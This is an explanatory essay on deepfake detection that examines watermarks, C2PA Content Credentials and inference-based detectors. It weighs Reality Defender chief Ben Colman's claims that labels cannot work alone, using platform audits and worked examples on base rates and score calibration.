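# Ben Colman on watermarks, content provenance and deepfake detection

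## What are watermarks, content credentials and inference-based detection?

A deepfake is audio, an image or a video that AI has made or altered so that it passes for a real person or event. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call that used a fake version of President Biden's voice. Ben Colman, co-founder and chief executive of the detection company Reality Defender, cited the case in written testimony to a US Senate committee (Colman, 2024). There are two main ways to detect deepfakes. In the first, whoever makes a file attaches a label stating its origin, and a checker looks for that label later. The second, inference-based detection, ignores labels and judges from the file's content alone whether AI made or altered it. Google, OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft all back labelling, but Colman thinks they rely on it too heavily.

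Colman came to the subject through bank security. He worked in engineering at Goldman Sachs from 2015 to 2017, where he helped turn the bank's cybersecurity work into commercial products. Before that he was an intern at Google. Goldman Sachs' *Q&A with Ben Colman, Co-Founder and CEO of Reality Defender* describes the internship as building privacy tools for consumers, while Reality Defender's company biography describes it as work with the partnerships team. Reality Defender launched in 2021 and took part in the start-up accelerator Y Combinator's winter 2022 batch. It sells to banks, media companies and governments, and Y Combinator's *Reality Defender* profile lists a staff of 54 in New York. In September 2026 the US audit and advisory firm KPMG LLP bought a minority stake on undisclosed terms, according to *KPMG LLP acquires stake in deepfake detection business Reality Defender* (Umesh,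 2026). KPMG plans to use the technology in its cyber and fraud-prevention practices.

In *The Inadequacy of Deepfake Watermarking*, Colman argues that labels cannot stop deepfakes on their own, because people who mean to deceive will not mark their work and often use open-source tools that add no mark. Protection therefore has to come from software that examines the media itself and estimates how likely it is that AI was involved.

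### Content Credentials

The main standard for provenance, meaning a record of where a file came from and how it was edited, belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. The coalition formed in 2021 out of an Adobe-led project and another led by Microsoft and the BBC, and it had more than 200 members by the time of NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide that the US National Security Agency wrote with Australian, Canadian and British agencies. The records that the standard defines go by the name Content Credentials. Take an image from an AI tool that supports them:

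1. The tool writes a set of statements about the file, which the standard calls assertions: that the file is new, that AI generated it, which program did so and when.
2. It computes a hash of the file. A hash is a short string of digits derived from the file's bytes, and changing even one of those bytes gives a different string. The hash goes into the record and ties it to this one file.
3. It signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key could have produced it. A certificate from an outside authority links the key to a named signer.
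4. Later, a checker recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank, and C2PA (2025) cites the long use of such certificates to defend the design. If someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a record that refers back to the old one, so the file builds up a history of these edits.

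C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a free checker that can return three results. "Valid" means that the record and the file are intact, though the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means that both are intact and the signer is on the list. The third result is that no credentials were found, either because the tool that made the file never wrote any or because they were lost in later handling.

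Content credentials don't verify that the statements in them are true. If a signer records that a photograph was taken in a certain city on a certain day, the cryptography establishes only who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. C2PA states this limit explicitly and presents credentials as a complement to fact-checking and deepfake detection.

Content credentials are easy to lose in practice because the record is metadata, stored in the file alongside the picture rather than in the picture itself. A screenshot copies the picture into a new file without the record. Resizing, converting the format or uploading to a social platform can also remove it. OpenAI has attached credentials to its images since 2024, but Weatherbed (2026), in *It's make or break time for AI labeling systems*, found that they had often disappeared once someone posted the image elsewhere.

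### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal in the pixels, sound or text, usually too faint for a person to notice. The generator (the AI model or tool that produces the media) includes an encoder that adds the signal, and a matching decoder checks for it afterwards. The most widely used system is Google DeepMind's SynthID.

A textbook scheme, simpler than SynthID, shows how a signal can be both invisible and readable. It assigns each pixel *i* of an image a secret value *w*ᵢ, chosen at random to be +1 or −1. The encoder changes each pixel's brightness *x*ᵢ to *x*ᵢ + *a* · *w*ᵢ, where *a* is tiny, such as one step on a scale of 256. To read the watermark, the decoder subtracts the image's average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its *w*ᵢ and averages the results. The picture is unrelated to the secret pattern, so its contribution nearly cancels out, leaving noise of about σ/√*N*, where *N*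 is the number of pixels and σ measures how much brightness varies across the image. The watermark's contribution averages to *a*. With a million pixels, σ = 50 and *a* = 1, the noise is about 0.05, so the signal is twenty times as large. Someone without the secret pattern has no obvious way to detect the watermark.

By the same arithmetic, cropping the image to a quarter of its size only doubles the noise, to 0.1, so the signal still stands out, provided the decoder can line the pattern up again. Heavy compression is a greater threat to the watermark because it smooths away faint detail and so shrinks *a*. SynthID's designers built it to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). But OpenAI, which now uses SynthID, warns customers that compression, added noise and editing can degrade the mark, and that an audio clip may be too short to carry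 a readable one.

Content Credentials can hold a detailed history, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark may survive the screenshot, but it holds very little data, and C2PA acknowledges that people can sometimes remove or forge one. OpenAI puts both into its images because they fail in different ways. The C2PA standard also allows a watermark to point to a stored copy of lost Content Credentials. A fingerprint, a number computed from the pixels or sound and kept on file for matching, is another way to find that copy.

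Colman's company, Reality Defender, has sometimes confused watermarks with content credentials. Its post *Deepfake Detection* describes a watermark as a "metadata stamp" and C2PA as a scheme for watermarking. The confusion is common enough that both C2PA and the NSA warn against it. The distinction matters because a screenshot easily strips metadata, which is a good objection to credentials but a much weaker one to watermarks. The company also writes in the post that provenance checks need the unaltered original for comparison. Content Credentials don't, because they use the hash in the signed record instead.

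### Inference-based detection

Inference-based detection doesn't require a file to have been marked. Engineers train a model on many files they know to be real or fake until it separates the two groups as well as they can manage. The model then estimates which group a new file belongs to. Brookings describes such detectors as looking for subtle but systematic patterns in AI output. Reality Defender gives the examples of visual artifacts, unnatural patterns in a voice, odd body movements and distorted facial expressions. Many of the patterns a model picks up have no everyday name.

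Inference-based detection doesn't need cooperation from the company that built the generator or the person using it, but its result is always an estimate. Reality Defender reports this estimate as a score from 1 to 99.

A detector can flag a real file as fake, which is a false positive, or pass a fake file as real, which is a false negative. Colman encountered false negatives at Goldman Sachs, which was testing voice-authentication products and found that some occasionally accepted a computer-generated voice as human. If a given detector is set to flag files on weaker evidence, it will catch more fakes but also flag more real files. Which error is worse depends on the user. A bank that wrongly doubts a caller can ask another security question, but a newspaper that wrongly calls a real video fake has published a false claim.

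Labels can also mislead. Weatherbed recalls that Instagram once put AI labels on pictures that photographers insisted they had taken themselves. To the photographers, this was a false positive like any other. More often, the problem is that a check finds nothing. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public checker that draws no conclusion when it finds no marks, because the image may have lost them. A user who takes "no signal found" to mean "real" can therefore mistake an AI-generated image for a real one, which is a false negative.

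### Labels for AI output and labels for real recordings

The label in the example above marked an image as made by AI, but a label can also mark something as recorded by a camera. Content Credentials can do both, because a camera can write and sign a record when it takes a picture, just as an image generator can when it makes one. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Google's Pixel 10 phones, announced in 2025, support the standard. In May 2026 Google said that Meta would start using C2PA metadata to tag Instagram photos that came from a camera. Google and OpenAI use SynthID only to mark content as made by AI.

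Labels on AI output and labels on real recordings depend on different people's cooperation. A label on AI output works only if the maker of the fake uses a tool that adds it and then leaves it in place. A label on a real recording depends on a photographer, newsroom or company that wants people to believe the recording, and a forger would have to counterfeit it. Wilson Center researchers, who interviewed watermarking specialists, frame this as a question of whether good-faith or bad-faith actors carry the burden of labelling, and report that some experts prefer marking real content for that reason. Colman's objection that deceivers won't label their work applies to labels on AI output, but not in the same way to a signed photograph.

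Content credentials can vouch for real recordings, but most genuine photographs carry none today, so a lack of credentials is weak evidence that a photograph is fake. C2PA nonetheless advises treating content with missing credentials "cautiously". The NSA and its partner agencies are more wary of distrusting such content. They point out that people withhold provenance for legitimate reasons such as privacy, and that missing information should not automatically make a file less trustworthy. They also expect that if credentials become widespread, the public may start to suspect anything without them.

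### Who labels, as of late 2026

Labelling grew quickly during 2026, mostly around Google's system. In November 2025, Kohli and Richardson (2025) had announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that users could ask Gemini, Google's AI assistant, whether Google's own AI had made or edited an image. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google (2026) said it was extending SynthID and Content Credentials checks to Search and Chrome. It also said that OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao, and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, were adopting SynthID. Nvidia had signed on in 2025. With a check in Chrome, people can look for a file's labels even on the many websites that never show them.

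On 19 May, OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, which already carried Content Credentials. It extended the watermark to supported audio on 31 July, and on 5 October it announced an expansion to text in the European Union, where the AI Act requires labelling. Its public checker recognises only OpenAI's marks. Google signed the EU's code of practice on labelling in July. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) listed Apple among the SynthID partners and complained that too many overlapping labels could confuse the people the rules are meant to help.

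On 7 October Google opened a standalone SynthID Detector to the public. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a way to check for content from Google and its partners. In May Google put the number of watermarked images and videos at more than 100 billion (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*), and by October at more than 180 billion (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*). These figures count what cooperating companies produce and don't measure what share of deceptive deepfakes carries a watermark.

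Content Credentials have spread more slowly by C2PA's strictest measure. In June 2025, the coalition opened a programme to test whether products implement the standard correctly and securely. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Products outside the programme can still write credentials, but other tools may not always be able to read them.

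Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the new SynthID Detector covers four companies. Apple's models will follow "soon", according to Romero (2026) in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*. Google bars bulk queries, so a social network could not use the public tool to screen everything its users upload. The detector finds no watermark in a fake from a generator outside the scheme, just as it finds none in a genuine photograph.

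## Why does Colman say that labels cannot work alone, and is he right?

Colman has argued against relying on labels since 2023, in blog posts, before the US Senate and in interviews. His case has five premises:

- People who mean to deceive use tools that add no label. Colman made this point in his post on watermarking, which is undated but apparently from May 2023, and he has repeated it ever since.
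- People can remove labels. He added this in autumn 2023 in *Dangerous Limitations in the AI Executive Order*, after President Biden signed an order that promised federal guidance on watermarking.
- People can forge labels, or put an AI label on real media to discredit it. This also comes from the executive-order post.
- AI companies should not police their own products, because they profit from them. He makes this charge in the executive-order post and in later interviews.
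- Ordinary users should not have to interpret labels. This goes back to the watermarking post.

Better engineering, or better behaviour by large companies, could in principle fix most of these problems. Neither can control which tool a deceiver picks.

### "Isn't effective" or "a fine solution"?

Colman's view of how much labels are worth depends on where he is speaking. The executive-order post says flatly that watermarking "isn't effective". Reality Defender's *Detecting the Future of Video Deepfakes Today* (2024), a company post from February, called for laws that enforce detection by "inference, not provenance". Colman was much milder when he answered questions at a Senate hearing on election deepfakes on 16 April 2024. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), he called the other witnesses' labelling proposals a "fantastic start" and described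 labels and detection as "two sides of the same coin".

In November 2024, Colman told Help Net Security, in *The limits of AI-based deepfake detection*, that both methods "can be and are highly efficacious", but that labelling needs AI companies and platforms to opt in. In August 2025, he launched a product on the technology forum Hacker News under the username bpcrd. He wrote there, in *Launch HN*, that practical problems made hash-based provenance methods "ineffective at best". Later that year he told Weatherbed, in *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*, that C2PA is "a fine solution", but not on its own.

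Colman's harshest lines about labels come from his company's blog and a product launch. His tone varies, but he makes two different claims, that labels don't work and that labels don't work alone. He is right that they don't work alone, but the stronger claim goes beyond the evidence, and he doesn't hold to it himself.

The organisations Colman criticises also accept that labels cannot work alone. C2PA describes its standard as "not a cure-all for misinformation". Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's content authenticity work, has written that he agrees with critics who doubt that signed metadata or watermarks alone can stop misinformation. The remaining dispute is over practice. In February 2026 Colman complained in The Verge's *If Big Tech cared about fighting AI slop, we wouldn’t be drowning in it* that the largest social platforms run their moderation as if malicious content came from only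 a few specific tools, which he called "the absolute wrong assumption".

### A deceiver's choice of tool

Before a viewer can see a notice that a fake is AI-made, the tool has to attach a label, the label has to survive, and a platform has to read it and show the result. So:

share of fakes with a visible notice = *p* × *s* × *r*

Here *p* is the share of fakes made with tools that label, *s* is the share of those labels that survive, and *r* is the share of surviving labels that platforms read and show. With invented values of *p* = 0.8, *s* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5, viewers would see a notice on 28% of fakes. If platforms raised *r* to 0.9, that would rise to about 50%. Even if every label survived and platforms showed them all, the figure could not exceed *p*, which is 80%.

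These are averages, and deceivers differ from the average user. If someone downloads an open-source generator that adds no label, *p* is zero for their fakes, so *s* and *r* don't matter. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 AI files come from people with nothing to hide, who use labelling tools 90% of the time, and 100 come from deceivers, who use them 20% of the time. With *s* and *r* both at 0.9, platforms would show a notice on about 656 of the harmless files and 16 of the deceptive ones. About 67% of all the files would carry a notice, but 84 of the 100 deceptive files would not.

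Plenty of deceivers are too lazy to avoid tools that label their output, though Colman told the senators that bad actors "by definition" don't play by the rules. A street magician with no particular technical skill made the fake Biden recording. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, understood that the voice came from software made by ElevenLabs, a commercial company. Another witness, Zohaib Ahmed, whose company Resemble AI makes synthetic voices and watermarks them, said attackers mostly weren't writing code, just using websites and phone apps. He took this as a reason to start with the companies that run the generators.

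ElevenLabs is now adopting SynthID, so a similar forger today might well produce a watermarked file. The watermark would do little for a voter who picked up the phone, because an ordinary phone line has no decoder to check for it. In the formula, *p* would be one and *r* would be zero. Detection had much the same gap. Colman told the senators that banks were scanning every incoming call but that nobody was protecting average consumers.

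Blumenthal replied to Colman that he assumed nobody would follow the rules voluntarily. He compared labelling rules to speed limits, which work because the police can catch and punish people who break them. He has a fair point that labelling doesn't have to be voluntary. But before the authorities can punish someone for an unlabelled fake, somebody has to establish that it is a fake, and the missing label doesn't help them do that. Rijul Gupta, who runs the detection company Deep Media, made this point at the hearing by saying that police need radar detectors.

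### What platforms do with the labels

Colman's argument is about people who set out to deceive, but labels also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. For an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%) as AI-generated. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve.

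Labeling has improved somewhat. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, Alexios Mantzarlis posted more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labeled a larger share of test posts than in October. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news metadata, explains many of the remaining gaps. Google and OpenAI declare AI content in C2PA records, while Meta's generator uses a simpler metadata tag that IPTC designed, and most platforms don't read both.

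| Platform | Share marked as AI, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's C2PA records and Meta's tag, but not Google's C2PA records |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not some Meta images |
| TikTok | About a third | Not some Meta images |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Apparently Meta's tag, but not C2PA records |

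LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, which matches their 67%. For OpenAI's content, *s* × *r* was effectively one on LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube. So these failures happen mostly because companies don't read each other's formats, which they could fix. Colman is right that labelling has worked badly in practice, but the audits don't show that it has to work badly.

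The audits used test posts, while AI Forensics looked at what TikTok and Instagram returned in search results. It found an AI notice on around half of the synthetic content on TikTok. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but that was based on only 13 posts.

### Removing and forging labels

In the executive-order post, Colman cites a 2023 University of Maryland study. He says the researchers found that people could easily remove watermarks, and could also add them to human-made images so that a checker would wrongly flag those images as AI. He adds that some companies sell such services. The study is good evidence that watermarks can be fragile. But it predates SynthID's spread to OpenAI and other companies in 2026, so it doesn't settle how well today's most common watermark resists a deliberate attack.

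There is less room for dispute about metadata. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight large social platforms, and all eight removed the marker that identified it as synthetic, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning, which it placed in the clip's description. A platform can read the metadata on upload and then discard it, as YouTube may have done, but anyone who later downloads the clip has no metadata to check.

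Visible marks are even weaker. Weatherbed describes a TikTok video with almost two million views, in which a man catches a baby that has apparently fallen from a window. Someone seems to have blurred out the mark added by Sora, OpenAI's video generator. TikTok showed no notice that the video was AI-generated, and thousands of commenters wondered whether it was real.

A forged label can do more harm than a missing one, because viewers who trust it believe something false instead of just being no better informed. Colman seems to rank the two backwards. He told the senators that the best case was a wrong watermark, which gives "a false sense of security", and the worst was no watermark at all. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, also worries about false confidence in content marked as genuine, and extends the concern to detectors.

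Content Credentials are harder to forge than watermarks, because a forger needs a signing key that checkers trust. In the Help Net Security interview, Colman worried that checks would become worthless if anyone could sign anything. C2PA's trust list partly addresses this. To join C2PA's conformance programme, a company has to sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that its product meets requirements such as protecting the signing key. The certificate records how secure the product is, and the issuing authority can revoke it.

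All of this controls who can sign, but a trusted signer can still sign something misleading. C2PA also lets a program attach a new record to a file that has lost its history, and trust then depends only on the latest signer. Credentials and watermarks are checked separately, so an image can have a valid record that contains no mention of AI and a watermark that identifies it as AI-made. A platform that checks only the credential would miss the contradiction.

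### Labels on real recordings

Colman's main premise is weaker against labels on real recordings, as the Hacker News exchange shows. A commenter proposed that websites sign the media they publish, so that browsers could warn people about unsigned files. Colman replied that sophisticated bad actors can get around such schemes and may not follow voluntary standards. But if a forger refuses to sign a fake, the browser would warn people about it.

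Other people in the thread had better objections. One described photographing an AI image on a high-resolution screen and uploading the photograph to Instagram, which would then sign it. Another replied that the signature would show only who uploaded the copy, so it would give the fake no undeserved credibility. That reply works if viewers check who signed the image, but it is less convincing if they take a badge to mean "real". A third commenter thought any scheme would fail if it required nearly all publishers to change how they work.

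Low coverage is probably the biggest obstacle. Suppose 10% of the photographs someone checks are fake, and no fake carries a camera's signed record. If 5% of genuine photographs carry one, a missing record raises the probability that a photograph is fake from 10% to only 10.5% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95)). If 95% of genuine photographs carry one, the probability rises to 69%. The Verge reported in February 2026 that camera makers such as Canon, Nikon, Sony and Leica were adding support slowly and mostly in new models, so the 5% case is much closer to the current situation.

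### The burden on users

The watermarking post was a response to a tool that showed people where an image had first appeared and how others had used it since. Colman objected that this information doesn't establish whether anyone altered the image, and that many users lack the skills to interpret it. He later told Weatherbed that the average person "should not worry about deepfake detection", which he sees as a job for platforms.

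Weatherbed's experience supports Colman's view. Weatherbed, a reporter who had covered Adobe's provenance work for three years, still took weeks to realise that every Sora video carries Content Credentials. On Instagram, The Verge found the "AI info" notice in tiny text under the account name, where a song title sometimes replaced it. Users had to open a menu to see the details.

But this is a complaint about how platforms display labels. Software can read a label without the user's help, and a platform can then show a plain warning. Detection also requires someone to make a judgement. Colman told the senators that his system might be 95% confident about one file and 62% confident about another, and he asked platforms, as a "bare minimum", to tell people that something might be fake and let them decide. The Verge also cites a study which found that transparency warnings seem insufficient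 to prevent harm from deepfakes. If that is right, the problem applies to any warning, whether a label or a detector triggered it.

### Who should do the checking?

Colman wrote in the executive-order post that nobody should expect companies competing to sell AI products to also build effective tools for overseeing them. In *How to Win the War Against AI Slop*, Colman (2026) says that most social platforms similarly have no financial incentive to stop fakes that bring in engagement and advertising. The Verge has made much the same criticism of Google, calling it "both the supplier and the solution".

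Some evidence suggests that companies neglect this work. On 2 August 2026, new rules in California and the European Union began to require makers of AI generators to offer public detectors for their own output. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no such detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that identified every image from its own generator. This fits Colman's account, though technical difficulty could produce the same result.

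Colman has a conflict of interest of his own. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "we need regulations to require the platforms themselves to use us", comparing this to the scans platforms already run for child abuse imagery. Such a law would bring customers to his company, Reality Defender. The executive-order post describes the company's models as "created without conflict of interest", which is hard to accept when the company gains if buyers lose faith in labels. Reality Defender isn't fully independent of the AI companies either. Colman told Help Net Security that early access to their unreleased generators is key to keeping detectors robust, and The Verge lists Reality Defender as a member of the C2PA initiative.

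Much of the best evidence for his view comes from journalists at Indicator and the Washington Post, who ran their own tests of the labels. The case for having outsiders test AI companies' labels also applies to detection companies' claims about their own accuracy.

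## How does detection without labels work, and what does its score mean?

Colman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Reality Defender assumes it will "never see the ground truth", meaning certain knowledge of whether a file is real or fake. It therefore gives its answers as probabilities, such as the 95% and 62% he mentioned. How reliable these probabilities are depends on how the software produces them and how common fakes are among the files it checks.

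### One image's path through the system

If a bank sends Reality Defender a new customer's photograph, the system doesn't need an original to compare it with. Colman, posting on Hacker News as bpcrd, wrote that the system also assumes someone has probably transcoded the file, or re-encoded it in another format or at another quality. *Image Detection*, a company help page by Essig, explains that engineers prepare for this by compressing, cropping and resizing the training images, so that the models learn to use traces that survive these changes.

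Several models then examine the image separately. A user in the bpcrd thread posted a response from the company's API, the interface through which other software submits files. It listed five image models and an ensemble, which combines their outputs. Huang, in *Image Detection*, another help page, explains the names:

| Model | What it detects |
|---|---|
| rd-cedar-img | Traces of GANs, an older type of generator that engineers train by pitting two neural networks against each other |
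| rd-elm-img | Traces of diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step |
| rd-oak-img | Face swaps |
| rd-pine-img | Signs of manipulation common to many techniques |
| rd-context-img | Problems with the picture as a whole |

The first four focus on faces, and the company now also runs a version of each on the full frame. According to Huang in *Audio Detection*, audio works much the same way, except that the models score speech in three-second segments before another model produces a result for the whole recording.

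Ben M says in *Understanding your Results* that the ensemble gives the diffusion model more weight on generated images and the face-swap model more weight on manipulated portraits. This makes sense because a face-swap model may correctly find no swap in a wholly generated image, and in a plain average, that low score would reduce the overall score.

The bank gets a score from 1 to 99 and a verdict of authentic, suspicious or manipulated. "Suspicious" covers a narrow range of scores where the evidence is inconclusive. Some files get no score. Reality Defender's API documentation lists reasons such as an image with no visible face, or a recording that is shorter than 1.5 seconds or has more than one speaker. Colman described the score to the senators as "one signal among many", so the bank would weigh it alongside whatever else it knows about the customer.

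### Frequency analysis

One technique behind the scores is "frequency domain analysis". Colman told the senators that Reality Defender used it to detect a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon. The photograph had spread on X, and by his account it caused a brief $100 billion fall in the stock market.

Mathematically, any image is a sum of wave patterns in which brightness rises and falls at regular intervals. Broad waves make up most of a clear sky, while hair and sharp edges need fine ones. A Fourier transform computes how strong each wave is. For a row of *N* pixels with brightness *x*ₙ, the strength of the wave that completes *k* cycles across the row is:

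|Σₙ *x*ₙ · e^(−2πi·*k*·*n*/*N*)|

Many generators build a small grid of values and then enlarge it into a full picture. Enlarging repeats the same arithmetic across the image, which can leave a faint, regular pattern. Suppose it makes pixels alternately one step too bright and one step too dark on a scale of 256, which nobody would notice. For the finest wave, where *k* = *N*/2, the formula multiplies the pixels alternately by +1 and −1 and adds them up. The picture's own content mostly cancels out while the errors accumulate, producing a spike that an ordinary photograph wouldn't have. The watermark decoder described earlier relies on the same kind of cancellation, but it needs a secret pattern that someone added on purpose.

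Compression tends to discard the finest waves first, which can erase the spike, and resizing can move the spike. Real photographs can also pick up suspicious patterns, and Ben M's help page lists upscaling and heavy compression among the causes of unexpected results. Frequency analysis is therefore useful evidence but not proof. Companies other than Colman's use it too. Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* describes a label-free detector, still in private preview, that checks for pixel-level artifacts, noise patterns and "spectral anomalies" (oddities in these same frequencies).

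The Pentagon picture is a slightly odd example for promoting Reality Defender's product, because it shows a building. Colman wrote on Hacker News that the company mostly tests its models on impersonations of people, which it considers the greatest risk to businesses. Its full-frame models should help with pictures of other things.

### Why several models help only if their mistakes differ

Suppose each of *n* models estimates how fake a file looks, with a random error of variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The variance of their average is:

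(1/*n*²)[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

With five models whose errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), this is 0.2σ², and the typical error falls by 55%. At ρ = 0.6 it is 0.68σ², and the typical error falls by only 18%. Adding more models at that correlation barely helps, since eight would give 0.65σ² and no number of models could get below 0.6σ².

Training each model on a different kind of manipulation should keep ρ low. But Reality Defender builds all its models itself, so their training files may well overlap, and bad compression can obscure the evidence in an image for all of them at once. Neither Colman nor the help pages give a figure for ρ, so a customer can infer little about the ensemble's reliability from the number of models.

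The same issue affects the video detector's ensemble score, which Huang says in *Video Detection* can be elevated even when all three models return low scores. This can be reasonable. Suppose 1% of videos are fake, and each model produces a result that is five times as likely for a fake as for a real video. One such result raises the probability of a fake to only about 5%. If the three results are independent, together they are 125 times as likely for a fake as for a real video, and the probability rises to 56%. But if all three come from the same blurry patch, they amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and the probability should stay near 5%.

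### Is a score of 95 a 95% probability?

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the files it scores 90 should be fake. A user in the bpcrd thread asked Colman whether he had checked this, and whether 99 out of 100 files with a score of 99% were manipulated. Colman doesn't appear to have answered.

His company has since described its scores as calibrated. Brinsmead, in *Understanding Your Image Scan Results*, calls the image result a "single calibrated Overall Results Score", and Huang uses similar wording for video and audio. Neither supports this by reporting what share of the files at each score turned out to be fake. "Calibrated" could also mean only that engineers put the models' outputs on a common scale before combining them.

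A detector can separate fakes from real files very well even if its scores are wrong as probabilities. Suppose one detector scores three files 60, 80 and 95, and another scores them 20, 50 and 90. If the two detectors also put all other files in the same order as each other, they can catch exactly the same fakes with suitable cut-offs, but their scores can't both be correct probabilities. scio's *Confidence Scores*, a page of software documentation, assumes only that the order of scores matters and deliberately ignores their scale. To make the scores match probabilities, engineers have to run files of known origin through the detector, count the fakes at each score and adjust the scores accordingly.

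Colman says Reality Defender limits its scores to between 1 and 99 because it never has the ground truth. But according to the company's API documentation, a single model's raw score can be exactly 0 or 1, and the software then adjusts the final score so that it never reaches 0 or 100. It is sensible not to claim certainty, but limiting the range doesn't make a score of 99 mean a 99% probability.

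It also isn't always clear what the score is a probability of. Ben M writes that the company's confidence scale covers both the amount of AI-generated content and the likelihood of manipulation. These can be very different. If a photographer uses AI to remove noise from a genuine picture, AI has altered the file, but nobody would call it a deepfake.

### A million uploads

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the files it flags. Suppose a platform scans a million uploads, and one in 1,000 is fake. Its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real files. These are invented figures, not Reality Defender's.

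- Of the 1,000 fakes, it flags 950.
- Of the 999,000 real files, it flags 9,990.

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged files, or 8.7%, are fake. The percentage is small because the base rate, the share of fakes among all the files checked, is low. At a bank's fraud desk where one file in ten is fake, 91% of the files flagged by the same detector would be fake.

The base rate also affects calibration. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on a test set in which half the files are fake. A score of 95 then means the evidence is 19 times as likely for a fake as for a real file (0.95/0.05). On the platform, where the odds of a fake start at 1 to 999, the same evidence raises the probability to only 1.9%. A score of 62 would mean about 0.16%. So a customer can't interpret a score without knowing what mix of files the company used to set the scale and how that mix compares with the customer's own.

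### Adding labels

Colman doesn't think detection should work alone either. He told Help Net Security that combined methods do better than single ones, and compared this to the "swiss cheese" approach in cybersecurity. Every layer has holes, but a fake gets through only if the holes line up. Similarly, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, concludes that no single technique is a comprehensive solution and suggests several layers of defence for high-risk uses such as election security.

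One way to combine layers is to flag a file if either check finds something. Colman seems to have this in mind when he tells Weatherbed that "if one thing doesn't catch it, another may". In the example above, the detector misses 50 fakes. If 20% of those carry a readable watermark, a watermark check catches 10 of them. But adding a layer this way also adds its false alarms. Reality Defender offers an optional check that uses a reverse image search and an AI model to judge an image's context. Brinsmead says that if this check finds manipulation and the other models don't, its result takes precedence. If it wrongly flagged 1% of real files, independently of the other models, false alarms in the example would rise from 9,990 to about 19,900.

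The other way is to use labels to sort the files that the detector has already flagged. Suppose Content Credentials are missing from 99% of fakes and 95% of real files, and that whether a file has them is independent of the detector's mistakes. The flagged files without credentials then include about 940 fakes and 9,490 real files, so the probability that one of them is fake is 9.0%, hardly more than the original 8.7%. If credentials become so common that only 10% of real files lack them, only 999 of the false alarms lack credentials, and the probability rises to about 48%. The platform could also set aside the flagged files that have credentials. This would remove the other 8,991 false alarms, but it would also miss about 10 fakes.

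Assuming independence can overstate the probability, because recompressing a photograph can both strip its credentials and make a detector more likely to flag it by mistake. If half of the wrongly flagged files had lost their credentials in this way, instead of 10%, the probability would be about 16%.

In *Where Provenance Fits in the Detection of Synthetic Media*, a Reality Defender article from 2026, Regan calls missing credentials a risk signal but not proof of a fake. Regan advises businesses to install detection first and then require credentials on the content they produce themselves. This order makes sense for files from outside, where missing credentials currently mean very little. Inside a business that controls its own cameras and software, nearly every genuine file could carry credentials, so a missing record would be much stronger evidence. Regan also writes that detection offers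 reassurance "that no synthetic media slips through undetected", but no detector can guarantee that, and Reality Defender's own scores stop at 99.

Reality Defender has moved towards labels. In 2024 Colman told the senators that "we don't touch any watermarking". The company's image scanner can now also read C2PA records and the tags that some generators leave in a file's metadata. If the metadata is the main evidence, the scanner gives a verdict without a score.

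### When the layers disagree

Microsoft Research's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, published in February 2026, summarises an evaluation of C2PA records, watermarks and fingerprints. It finds that a checker can verify a file's history with high confidence if its C2PA record was created and signed in a secure environment. Linking the record to an invisible watermark, as the C2PA standard allows, makes this possible for more files. Records from ordinary offline cameras don't allow the same confidence unless the cameras have secure hardware to protect signing.

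This kind of layering would make labels more common and trustworthy, bringing the 48% case closer. But none of the three methods helps with a fake that nobody marked or registered. Microsoft also warns of attacks that reverse the signals, making real media appear synthetic and vice versa.

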